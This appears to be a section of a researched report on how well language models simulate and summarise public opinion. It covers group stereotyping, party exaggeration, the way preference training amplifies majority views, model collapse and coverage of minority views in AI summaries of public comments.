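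This is probably because the training data gave one national answer to each question and contained nothing about how Mexicans differ from one another. Similarly, if a town fine-tuned a model on its residents' average views, the model could estimate the average more accurately but become less accurate about who disagrees.

Training on a group's own writing has a different weakness: the model can still misrepresent which opinions go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted model with one that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by Germans, liberals, older people and other groups. The fine-tuned model came closer to each group's answers on individual questions. The prompted model was slightly better at reproducing the links between opinions, but neither did this well. A simulated poll might therefore be about right on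 support for the street closure and for a bus lane, but still mislead the council about whether the same people support both.

### Do models exaggerate party differences?

The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from American politics. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. On health insurance, for example, respondents place themselves on a scale from 1 (government insurance for everyone) to 7 (private insurance), then say where they think each party stands. The researchers asked six models to place the parties too, and compared the models' and respondents' guesses with the average positions of people who identify as Democrats or Republicans.

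If Republicans average 4.5 on this scale and Democrats 3.5, a guess of 5.0 for the Republican Party overshoots by half the real gap. Across the ten questions, people overshot by an average of 44% of the gap. The models overshot by between 59% (Llama 3 8B) and 166% (GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro), with GPT-4 at 89%. The results varied widely around these averages, so the order of the models means little, but all six overshot by more than people did.

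Some of this apparent exaggeration may come from the question, which asks where the *party* stands. A party's programme can be more extreme than its average supporter's views, so a model that described the programme accurately would seem to exaggerate. Comparing the models' answers with people's answers to the same question is fairer, but the models may draw on more information about party programmes than most voters have.

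Jeoung and colleagues also measured how heavily the models' answers favoured whichever position most distinguishes one party from the other. Asking for reasons lowered this score for all six models on the election questions. GPT-4's score fell from 115 to 33, still above the 18 in the real survey answers.

In a newer experiment, only some models exaggerated partisan differences. Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, gave five models descriptions of 100 real survey respondents and had each simulated person choose friends from the others. Two Llama models and the larger of two Qwen models separated Democrats from Republicans more sharply than the respondents' own reports did. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest errors, more than one point on a five-point scale. The smaller Qwen model and Mistral 7B instead gave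 almost everyone too few Republican friends. The survey had asked about "friends or family", while the simulated people chose only friends. Since people don't choose their families, this difference may explain some of the extra separation.

### Stereotypes and sameness within a group

A model's account of a group can get the average right and still misrepresent the people in it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then asked four models to speak as members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, and checked whether the models' answers were more like those of the real members or those of the imitators.

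For some groups, the models often sounded more like people imitating the group than like its members. On questions about life in American society, this was true for people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons and for non-binary people in 16 of 24. On political questions, it was true for people with impaired vision in 27 of 48 comparisons and for non-binary people in 32 of 48. For White people, it was true in 23 of 24 comparisons about life in American society, but in only 15 of 48 on political questions.

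When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues trace this kind of answer to the training text. People rarely state their own identity when they write about immigration, so text that mentions blindness is often about blind people, and much of it is written by sighted people. For the same reason, a model asked to speak for the disabled drivers who worry about reaching the pharmacy might talk about disability in general and never mention the pharmacy.

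The models' answers were also too similar to one another. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve this. By the time GPT-4's wording was as varied as people's, it was writing nonsense, and its answers still had a narrower range of meanings than people's. Giving the model a name common in a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of real members, but differences remained.

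All four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models to predict the most likely text, but they make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on human feedback.

A model that makes members of the same group seem too alike can also exaggerate the differences between groups. If the model must choose between support and opposition, and always gives a group's most likely answer, 30% support in group A becomes 0% and 70% support in group C becomes 100%. Each group then looks unanimous and the two look completely opposed, so a study that finds flattening within groups and one that finds exaggeration between them can both be right.

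Gong and colleagues reduced the problem by asking the model for percentages instead of having it role-play. They first had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 policy questions as a member of each of 20 American groups, 20 times per question, and often received the same answer all 20 times. They then asked it, once per question, what percentage of the group would choose each option. The percentages were closer to the real survey than the role-played answers were for 77.3% of the 1,680 pairs of group and question. Role-play could still do better where a group was nearly unanimous. A model's stated percentages can differ from the answers it gives when it has to choose, but that matters less here because the council wants the group's opinion, not the model's.

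### Which groups do models predict best?

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well language models predict people's actual policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the two main candidates' programmes and included tackling tax evasion and privatising state companies. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers, describing each volunteer by age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and had the models predict the choices of the other half.

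The models were correct about 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They generally did better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's.

All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than others. Three were also slightly better at predicting younger participants. Unequal numbers in the training data don't explain these gaps, which remained when Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on samples with equal numbers from each group. But liberals or graduates may have agreed with one another more, which would make them easier for any method to predict. The volunteers were also few and self-selected, so the result is a reason to check for such gaps elsewhere but doesn't show how large they are.

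Gong and colleagues also found that errors were about 0.015 larger for conservatives, compared with an average error of 0.09. Race and gender made almost no difference to overall error. Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, found that ChatGPT simulated opinion more accurately in Western, English-speaking and developed countries than elsewhere.

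The gaps may shrink when a model has to infer less about people, as in voting advice tools, which recommend parties based on people's policy views. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's recommendations with those of a model built on expert judgments. The only significant group bias it found was slightly worse recommendations for older voters. People with little education or little interest in politics gained the most from the advice, probably because they had known the least about the parties.

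A gap can also appear on one subject but not on another. Race made little difference in Gong and colleagues' results, but *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* reported that models tended to underestimate how much Black Americans worry about climate change. Such inconsistency has led some researchers to doubt that models favour particular groups at all.

### Machine bias

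Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, agree that language models are poor substitutes for survey respondents. They found that the models' errors were large but favoured different groups on different topics, a pattern they call "machine bias". They therefore reject the usual explanation that models have absorbed the outlook of a dominant social group, since the errors would then consistently favour that group.

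Their explanation is that a model gives nearly the same answer to a question whichever group it is supposed to speak for. If a model reports roughly 50% support for the street closure in every group, it will be right about group B and 20 points off for A and C. If it then reports 70% support for a bus lane in every group, it will look like an expert on whichever group is actually at 70%, even though it has no special insight into that group or into B.

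Boelaert and colleagues assembled the survey groups and prompts that da Silva and colleagues later reused. On the happiness question, the median distance between real groups was 0.115, compared with 0.033 between Mixtral's versions of them. The distance between a group's real answers and the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in the model's errors. This distance mattered more than the group's demographic traits in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. A simple statistical model using those traits predicted the groups' answers better than the language models did.

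*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reached a similar conclusion after testing 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to pick answers by their position or label, such as "A". When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers became close to random, so the models seemed to match whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, which is also why Mongolia ranked high.

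Machine bias is probably the best explanation of how most of these errors arise. The claim that they favour no group is less certain, because it rests on four topics, and the only political one was where people place themselves between left and right. On disputed American policies, most current models' default answers are closer to those of Democrats. A model that keeps giving these answers will be wrong about Republicans on one issue after another. The mechanism that produces scattered errors about happiness and trust can therefore also produce a consistent political skew.

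### Better results from European surveys

Imam's study of European surveys, published in November 2026, is the strongest evidence that current models can predict something about group differences. He told Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group had answered. In a random sample of 400 combinations of group and question, he found 382 differences from the national result that were probably too large to be sampling noise. The models got the direction right for 79.3% to 82.9% of these differences, depending on the model and the prompt.

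In that range, an answer counts as half right if the model left the national figure unchanged, which happened for 14% to 20% of the differences. When the models did change the figure, 87% to 88% of the changes were in the right direction.

Imam founded the company that sells a simulation tool based on his model, which scored 84.3%. He had little reason to inflate the results of Claude, a competitor, so his commercial interest casts little doubt on Claude's figures. A more serious limitation is that a statistical model using only how each group usually differs from the national figure scored 76.8%, so much of what Claude got right could be predicted from the same groups' answers to earlier questions. Getting the direction right is also a modest achievement, because a model that reports 10% for group A and 90% for group C gets both directions right.

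### Why do the results differ?

The Claude models were given the correct national figure and only had to adjust it, whereas the models in da Silva and colleagues' *Population Fidelity* study had to play individuals and arrive at the average without being given it. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that playing individuals is the harder way to estimate a group's views. The models also differed, since most of da Silva and colleagues' results came from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

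The scores measure different things, too. A report that swaps groups A and C gets a perfect structure score but has the wrong direction for both groups. The structure score also depends on ranking the distances between thousands of pairs of groups, and many of those distances differ only slightly.

Sampling noise makes that ranking harder because some of the survey groups contain only about 20 people. If two populations are both split evenly on a yes-or-no question, random samples of 20 from each will differ by 12 or 13 points on average. Even a model that reproduced every group's true opinion would therefore score below 1 on structure. Imam removed most of this noise by counting only large differences. For a group of 20 and a national figure of 50%, the difference had to be about 22 points.

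Sampling noise also makes real groups look further apart than they are, which can make a model's smoother estimates look flattened. But noise can't explain most of the flattening. In one of da Silva and colleagues' two methods, the model gave one randomly drawn answer for each real respondent, so its results also contained sampling noise. Those results still showed too little difference between groups in 22 of 28 cases.

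A current model that starts from a reliable overall figure can therefore often tell which way a large, familiar group will differ on a familiar kind of question. It is less dependable for a small group or a new local proposal. On travel surveys, which differ from most of its training data, Imam's own model got the direction of group differences right only 56% of the time. In his simulation of the metro closure, a standard transport formula estimated that 9.3% of affected passengers would change their behaviour. His model put the figure at 11.8% when given that estimate and at 45% without it, and in the second case the length of the delay made almost no difference. The closure has not happened yet, so neither of the model's figures can be checked against the outcome. A council planning to close a shopping street for the first time may have no such estimate to give the model.

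## Why does training strengthen a majority opinion?

Suppose a pretrained language model is equally likely to say that a town should or shouldn't close its shopping street to cars. Its developer shows people both answers, and 60% prefer the one in favour. After preference training, the model might give that answer 60% of the time, 98% of the time or every time, depending partly on a setting that the developer chooses. Experiments on open models show that answers also become less varied at other stages of training.

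### Who writes the text and who rates the answers

A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote its training text. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that pretrained models from two companies resembled much the same groups because both companies trained on snapshots of the internet, which had similar pools of writers.

According to OpenAI's 2022 description, most of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were young, had a college degree and were White or Southeast Asian, and almost none were 65 or over. OpenAI's feedback-trained models also matched the opinions of graduates well and those of older people poorly. The models may have copied their raters' opinions, but Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that they did, because OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial systems.

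*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models from other developers. Reward models are programs that learn from raters' choices how to score new answers. On Pew's survey questions, the scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, and the order of the groups was fairly similar across the seven models. The paper converts the scores into percentages for each option, so the ranking may partly reflect which groups' answers are most evenly spread, the same weakness that put Mongolia second. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human feedback always pulls a model toward the opinions of liberal graduates.

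Raters may also favour answers that sound familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to choose answers that already have a high probability under the pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a perfectly representative panel could have this habit, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

### How ratings become a single reward

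Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They often disagree: Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two early projects. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

**share of raters who prefer answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))**

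Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41.

The gap depends on how large the minority is but not on who belongs to it. Because each answer has only one score, the gap can be the same whether the town is unsure or divided. It is 0.41 if every rater finds the two answers almost equally good and 60% happen to pick the first. It is also 0.41 if 60% of the raters live in the centre and all choose the first answer, while 40% live in the outskirts and all choose the second.

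### What optimisation does to a 60–40 split

The developer next adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a high average reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that, without any restraint, the best strategy is always to give the answer with the highest reward. If raters split 51–49, the model would then give the majority's answer 100% of the time.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The training objective becomes:

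**average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)**

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The model that maximises this objective is:

**π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)**

- x is the prompt and y is a possible answer.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x.
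- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that answer.
- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.
- Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof starts by dividing the objective by β, which doesn't change which model is best. For a given prompt, the objective is then the average of r/β − log(π/π_ref) over the model's answers, which equals the average of log(π_ref × exp(r/β) / π). If π\* is the formula's solution, then π_ref × exp(r/β) equals π\* × Z, so the objective is log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). Training cannot change Z, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best model.

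With only two answers, Z cancels out and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

**odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds)^(1/β)**

Raters who split 60–40 have odds of 1.5 in favour of answer 1.

| Answer 1 before training | β | Odds after training | Answer 1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 | 98.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 | 93.1% |
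| 90% | 0.1 | 9 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 519 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.11 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17 | 14.3% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only when it starts out balanced and β is 1. With a weaker penalty (a smaller β), a modest majority becomes nearly unanimous. If the model already gives answer 1 90% of the time, no value of β can bring that down to the raters' 60%, because the raters also prefer answer 1 and training can only raise its share. If the model starts at 10%, answer 1 can remain in the minority after training, even though the raters prefer it. Training may therefore strengthen the pretrained model's majority rather than the raters'.

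Training doesn't correct the model's initial bias even when the public is evenly divided. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. If raters split 50–50 over the street closure, both answers earn the same reward, and a model that starts at 90% in favour stays at 90%.

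Researchers disagree about why training strengthens a majority opinion. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, which ties the trained model to the reference model's lean. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the effect to maximizing average reward and describes the penalty as limiting it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise reports that a model's answers keep getting less varied without a penalty. Both accounts follow from the same formula. Raising β strengthens the penalty, which protects the minority answer if the reference model is balanced but also preserves any lean the reference model already has.

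The formula gives the result of perfect training, which real training may never reach. Stopping early reduces the distortion, though Xiao and colleagues note that this can't eliminate it. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since only their ratio matters. Reward models often produce rewards on the wrong scale, for example by exaggerating the differences in their training data, and β can partly correct for this. Training with β = 0.1 therefore does not necessarily turn 60% into 98%.

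The product can remove the remaining variety when it picks an answer. If it always returns the most likely one, a model with a 60% probability of supporting the closure will support it every time. If it draws answers at random, the temperature setting affects a one-word answer the same way β affects the raters' odds. It raises the model's odds to the power of one over the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.5, 60% becomes 69%.

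### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. They looked for it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of answers to the same prompt and calculating how likely the reference model was to give one answer rather than the other. This probability was often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward models' preferences were more even.

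The extreme results are weak evidence about opinions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may explain them. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. Two replies that support the closure in different words could also differ in probability as much as two replies that disagree about it.

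Preference matching, a proposed remedy, replaces the penalty for departing from the reference model with a bonus for variety. The model is trained to maximise the average of r − log π, where r is an answer's reward and π is the probability the model gives that answer. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r), so a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split in the answers, regardless of which answer the reference model favoured.

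In practice, the plain version produced garbled text, because the bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over all possible strings of words, and nearly all of them are nonsense. One sample repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With the best cut-off for each setting, this reduced the distance between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 13% to 41%. But the models' output was less varied overall than after standard training. Because the method copies the reward model's preferences, it would also reproduce the skew of an unrepresentative panel of raters.

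GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare answers until all good answers are equally likely. In their experiments, this made answers more varied without reducing quality. The method would suit a task with several correct solutions better than a summary of public opinion, where a proposal that 5% of residents support would appear as often as one that half of them support.

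### The trilemma and the 99% figure

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no adjustment to RLHF can fully solve the problem. According to their "alignment trilemma", a system cannot simultaneously represent diverse human values, withstand manipulation and changing conditions, and remain affordable to train. They say current systems sacrifice representation by learning from 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar raters, when representing the world's population would take 10 million to 100 million.

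This position paper reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that its worst-case reasoning may overstate the downsides in particular settings. Its definition of representation also offers little protection to minorities, because it requires only that the system accurately estimate how much people value the model's behaviour *on average*. A model could meet that standard while ignoring the 40% of a town who oppose the street closure.

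The paper also says that RLHF models give more than 99% probability to majority opinions, which it attributes to an unnamed "recent study". Xiao and colleagues make a similar claim and cite Santurkar and colleagues, who are probably the original source for both. But Santurkar and colleagues' figure describes only text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete model that they say behaved differently from the others they tested. The views it favoured were those of liberals and moderates, not necessarily those of the national majority. The figure is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general and isn't evidence about current models.

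### Comparing models before and after post-training

A more direct test is to compare a pretrained model with the same model after post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, August 2026) makes this comparison for three pairs of open models, using 59 Pew questions about the economy and seven conditions: no named group, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people on upper incomes and Protestants.

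Each model answered in its own words as if it were one person in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. Separately, each model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey, so lower is better.

| Model | Playing individuals: pretrained | Playing individuals: post-trained | Estimating percentages: pretrained | Estimating percentages: post-trained |
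|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Post-training made all three models worse at simulating individuals but made two of them better at estimating percentages. The models still had their information about public opinion, but their individual answers no longer reflected it. The pretrained models were not especially good either. They beat an even split of 25% on each option, which would have scored 27.1%, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On the earth mover's distance, which gives credit for near misses, they beat the even split in 20 of 21.

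Post-training also exaggerated the differences between groups. The pretrained models put groups about 70% as far apart as they were in the survey, while the post-trained models put them about twice as far apart as in the survey and reproduced the pattern of differences less accurately. A model that always gives each group's most likely answer widens the gap between groups whose most likely answers differ, but erases it between groups that share one. This may be why the gaps widened here, where four of the six groups were political, while da Silva and colleagues mostly found flattening when they compared groups by traits such as age and education.

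Because the two models in each pair share the same pretraining, post-training very probably causes most of the gap between them. The comparison is imperfect, since the pretrained models continued an interview transcript while the post-trained models were told to play a person. But Grief-Albert and colleagues set a high temperature for the post-trained models to encourage variety, and those models' answers were still much more alike. The experiment does not show which stage of post-training is responsible.

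### Narrowing before preference training

Other experiments show that answers begin to narrow before preference training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick answers at random in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They then measured what share of the answers would have to change to match the target. For the open model OLMo 2, the error after each stage was:

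| Stage | Error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 32.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from rated pairs without a separate reward model | 41.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 44.2% |

About 40% of the increase came from fine-tuning on examples, before the model had learned from any ratings. Mistral 7B's error rose from 20% to 45%, even though its public description mentions no RLHF. The formula for preference training therefore can't explain the whole effect. But more training does not always narrow a model. A version of Qwen2.5 that was pretrained further, mostly on code, did slightly better than the original.

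The choice of training examples also affects how much variety a model's answers lose at each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt with successive versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by two other AI models removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety. A version fine-tuned on examples from more sources had lost only 38% at the same stage, although it had started from the narrower version. It lost another 23 percentage points during DPO, while the narrower version lost four. By the end of training, both had kept only a little over a third of the original variety.

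Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because a model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes also gives less varied answers. That justification is weaker for PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics. On PRISM, the version trained on two models' reasoning lost 78% of its variety, but a separate measure showed that its answers still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

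Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of their variety. Their rewards came largely from tasks such as mathematics and coding rather than from people's opinions, so the result is only weak evidence of how RLHF would affect a model's answers on questions that divide the public. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give more varied answers than the humans they are meant to match.

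### When models learn from other models

Developers now train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which could strengthen the majority opinion again with each generation. In the street closure example, each round of preference training at β = 1 multiplies the odds by 1.5. If every new model started with the previous model's opinions and raters kept splitting 60–40, support would rise from 50% to 60% after one generation, 88% after five and 98.3% after ten. A single round at β = 0.1 would also bring it to 98.3%.

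Fresh human text would limit the rise in support. If each generation started from an equal mix of the previous model's opinions and those of an evenly divided public, support would level off at about 69%.

Rare opinions can also disappear by chance. If one text in 100,000 proposes a six-month trial, a random sample of 100,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no such proposal. A model trained only on such a sample has no example of the idea to pass on.

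"Model collapse" is the loss of variety in models that learn from other models' output. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), theorists have proved that variety shrinks toward zero when each generation's output completely replaces the earlier data. When developers add the output to the original human data instead, the process can remain stable. The paper also cites an argument that collapse would affect marginalised communities and speakers of less common languages sooner, because they are already scarce in the data. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement.

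The 62% loss measured in Olmo 3 shows one model narrowing after it learned from other models. But many of the examples behind the 38% figure also came from AI models, so relying on only two sources may have done more harm than simply using AI text. None of these experiments follows opinions on a disputed policy through several generations.

### Commercial models

Outsiders can measure a commercial model's answers but can seldom examine the training that produced them. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play survey respondents and asked each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of attempts. On some of the tasks with stated proportions, producing a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2.

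These results show that a commercial model's answers can concentrate on one option, but not why. Explaining this would require the pretrained version for comparison, the reward model, the value of β and the point at which training stopped. Post-training narrowed the answers in every open model family that Jang and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues compared, so it probably does so in many commercial models too. Inferring which group's opinion the model will favour is much harder. Even if a council knew that 60% of a developer's raters had favoured closing streets to cars, it could not tell whether the finished model would favour it 14% of the time or 98%.

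## Whose views do AI summaries of public comments leave out?

When a model condenses thousands of consultation comments into a few pages, it may leave out some of the public's views. In a consultation on a street closure, for example, the model can draw on what pensioners and shopkeepers wrote, whereas a model answering a poll question has to supply their opinions itself.

Researchers check what a summary has kept by measuring coverage, which is how closely any part of the summary matches a particular comment. Suppose a resident writes that the closure would stop disabled drivers from reaching the pharmacy. A summary that reports this objection covers the comment well. One that mentions "accessibility concerns" covers it partly, and one that discusses only traffic and trade doesn't cover it at all. If one kind of comment has lower average coverage than the rest, the summary is skewed against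 it.

### How a comment gets lost

A length limit alone guarantees that a summary will leave something out, whether a person or an AI writes it. If the council's four thousand comments average 80 words, a two-page summary of 800 words has room for one word in every 400. If the summary gave each view space in proportion to its support, the six-month trial, which 5% of commenters want, would get 40 words, enough to explain it. A proposal from 20 residents would get four words, too few to explain it.

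A model may also underrepresent rare views, because a point that appears once among hundreds of similar comments is easy to drop or fold into the nearest common theme, especially if its wording is unusual. The loss of variety during training could make this worse, although the experiments on training measured models' own answers, not their summaries.

How often a point appears in public comments is a poor guide to what officials need to know. In the United States, federal agencies publish proposed regulations and invite comments before finalising them. Courts interpret the law as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments, and a single engineer's objection can be significant. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments from this process. When agencies added new provisions, they directly adopted wording from 26% of the comments that the researchers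 linked to those provisions. The collection includes a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation that drew about 25 million comments. Many of these were near-copies from organised campaigns, so a summary that ranked points by frequency would put the campaigns' templates first.

Models also tend to write in a formal, general style. Spangher and colleagues asked language models for feedback on proposed regulations, and only 18% to 30% of it matched what real commenters had said. The models criticised proposals broadly but included few of the specific details, citations and first-hand experiences that people did. Most models agreed with the government's claims most often (up to 68%) and with labour unions' claims least often (as few as 26%). The experiment tested how models write comments rather than how they summarise them, and a model might accurately report an objection it would not have raised.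 But the same style in a summary could reduce an account of pushing a wheelchair half a mile to the pharmacy to "accessibility concerns".

Rewriting can also hide who is speaking. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that automatic classifiers more often labelled an author a Democrat after a model had rewritten the text, even when the author was a Republican. The classifiers responded to wording, so the opinions may not have changed.

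### DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested coverage with a collection called DeliberationBank. They recruited 300 Americans to answer each of ten questions in their own words, which gave them 3,000 opinions. Five questions had two clear sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how the tipping system should change.

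Five language models then summarised sets of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own view of the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. None of these raters had written any of the opinions in the summary, so they might give it a low rating because nobody in the original group shared their view, even if the model left nothing out.

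The researchers used 80% of these judgments to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would score a given summary. On the remaining 20%, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model the researchers tried as a judge. DeliberationJudge takes only about 0.03 seconds per opinion, so the researchers could score summaries from 18 models against every opinion that had gone into them.

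The 18 models had fairly similar scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, their averages across the four qualities ranged from 0.550 for the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

### Two kinds of minority

To test how well summaries cover minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined the minority in two ways.

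For one definition of the minority, the researchers asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who answered yes counted as the minority, and those who were unsure counted as part of the majority.

The other definition relied on the text. A program converted each opinion into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar opinions lie close together. The researchers grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic, then calculated a "local outlier factor" for each opinion, which compares how crowded the space is around that opinion and around its 20 nearest neighbors. A value well above 1 means the opinion is unusually isolated. The researchers classified the most isolated 10% in each group as the minority. One was that tariffs restart useful conversations about race, and another described using AI to help brew kombucha.

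The table shows how far the judge's score for representation fell below the score for everyone else's opinions.

| Opinions | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI | Average gap on the ten original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people who thought they were in the minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | not tested |
| Statistically unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Chosen at random | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001 |

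The random subsets were the same size as the unusual ones, so the gap isn't due to a difference in size.

The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with fewer than 10% of those in either minority belonging to both. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people asked about tariffs were in both minorities, compared with about 12 expected by chance. For AI, the numbers are about 26 and 20. People who feel out of step with the country often hold common views, and people who make unusual arguments often don't realise it. A council that asked residents whether they felt outnumbered would therefore find few of the distinctive comments.

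Neither minority is a demographic group. The researchers looked for unusual opinions within each stance, so someone on the less popular side of the tariff question belongs to the statistical minority only if their reasoning is rare.

### How large is a gap of 0.08?

These gaps are larger than they look on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers reserved the ends of the scale for comparisons between pairs of summaries, so ratings from 1 to 5 occupy only the range from 0.25 to 0.75, and one rating point is worth 0.125. The largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of a point, roughly as if two in every three people in the minority had rated the summary one point lower. The average gap, 0.036, is just under a third of a point and half the difference between the best and worst overall scores among the 18 models.

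The more serious doubt is whether the judge is accurate. Its correlation with human ratings of representation was 0.47 on the original ten topics but only 0.20 on two new ones, school phone bans and flexible work. Even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1, because each rating came from only one person and people with similar views can rate the same summary differently. Random errors also tend to cancel out when averaged over many opinions, so a judge that is unreliable for individuals can still detect a difference between groups.

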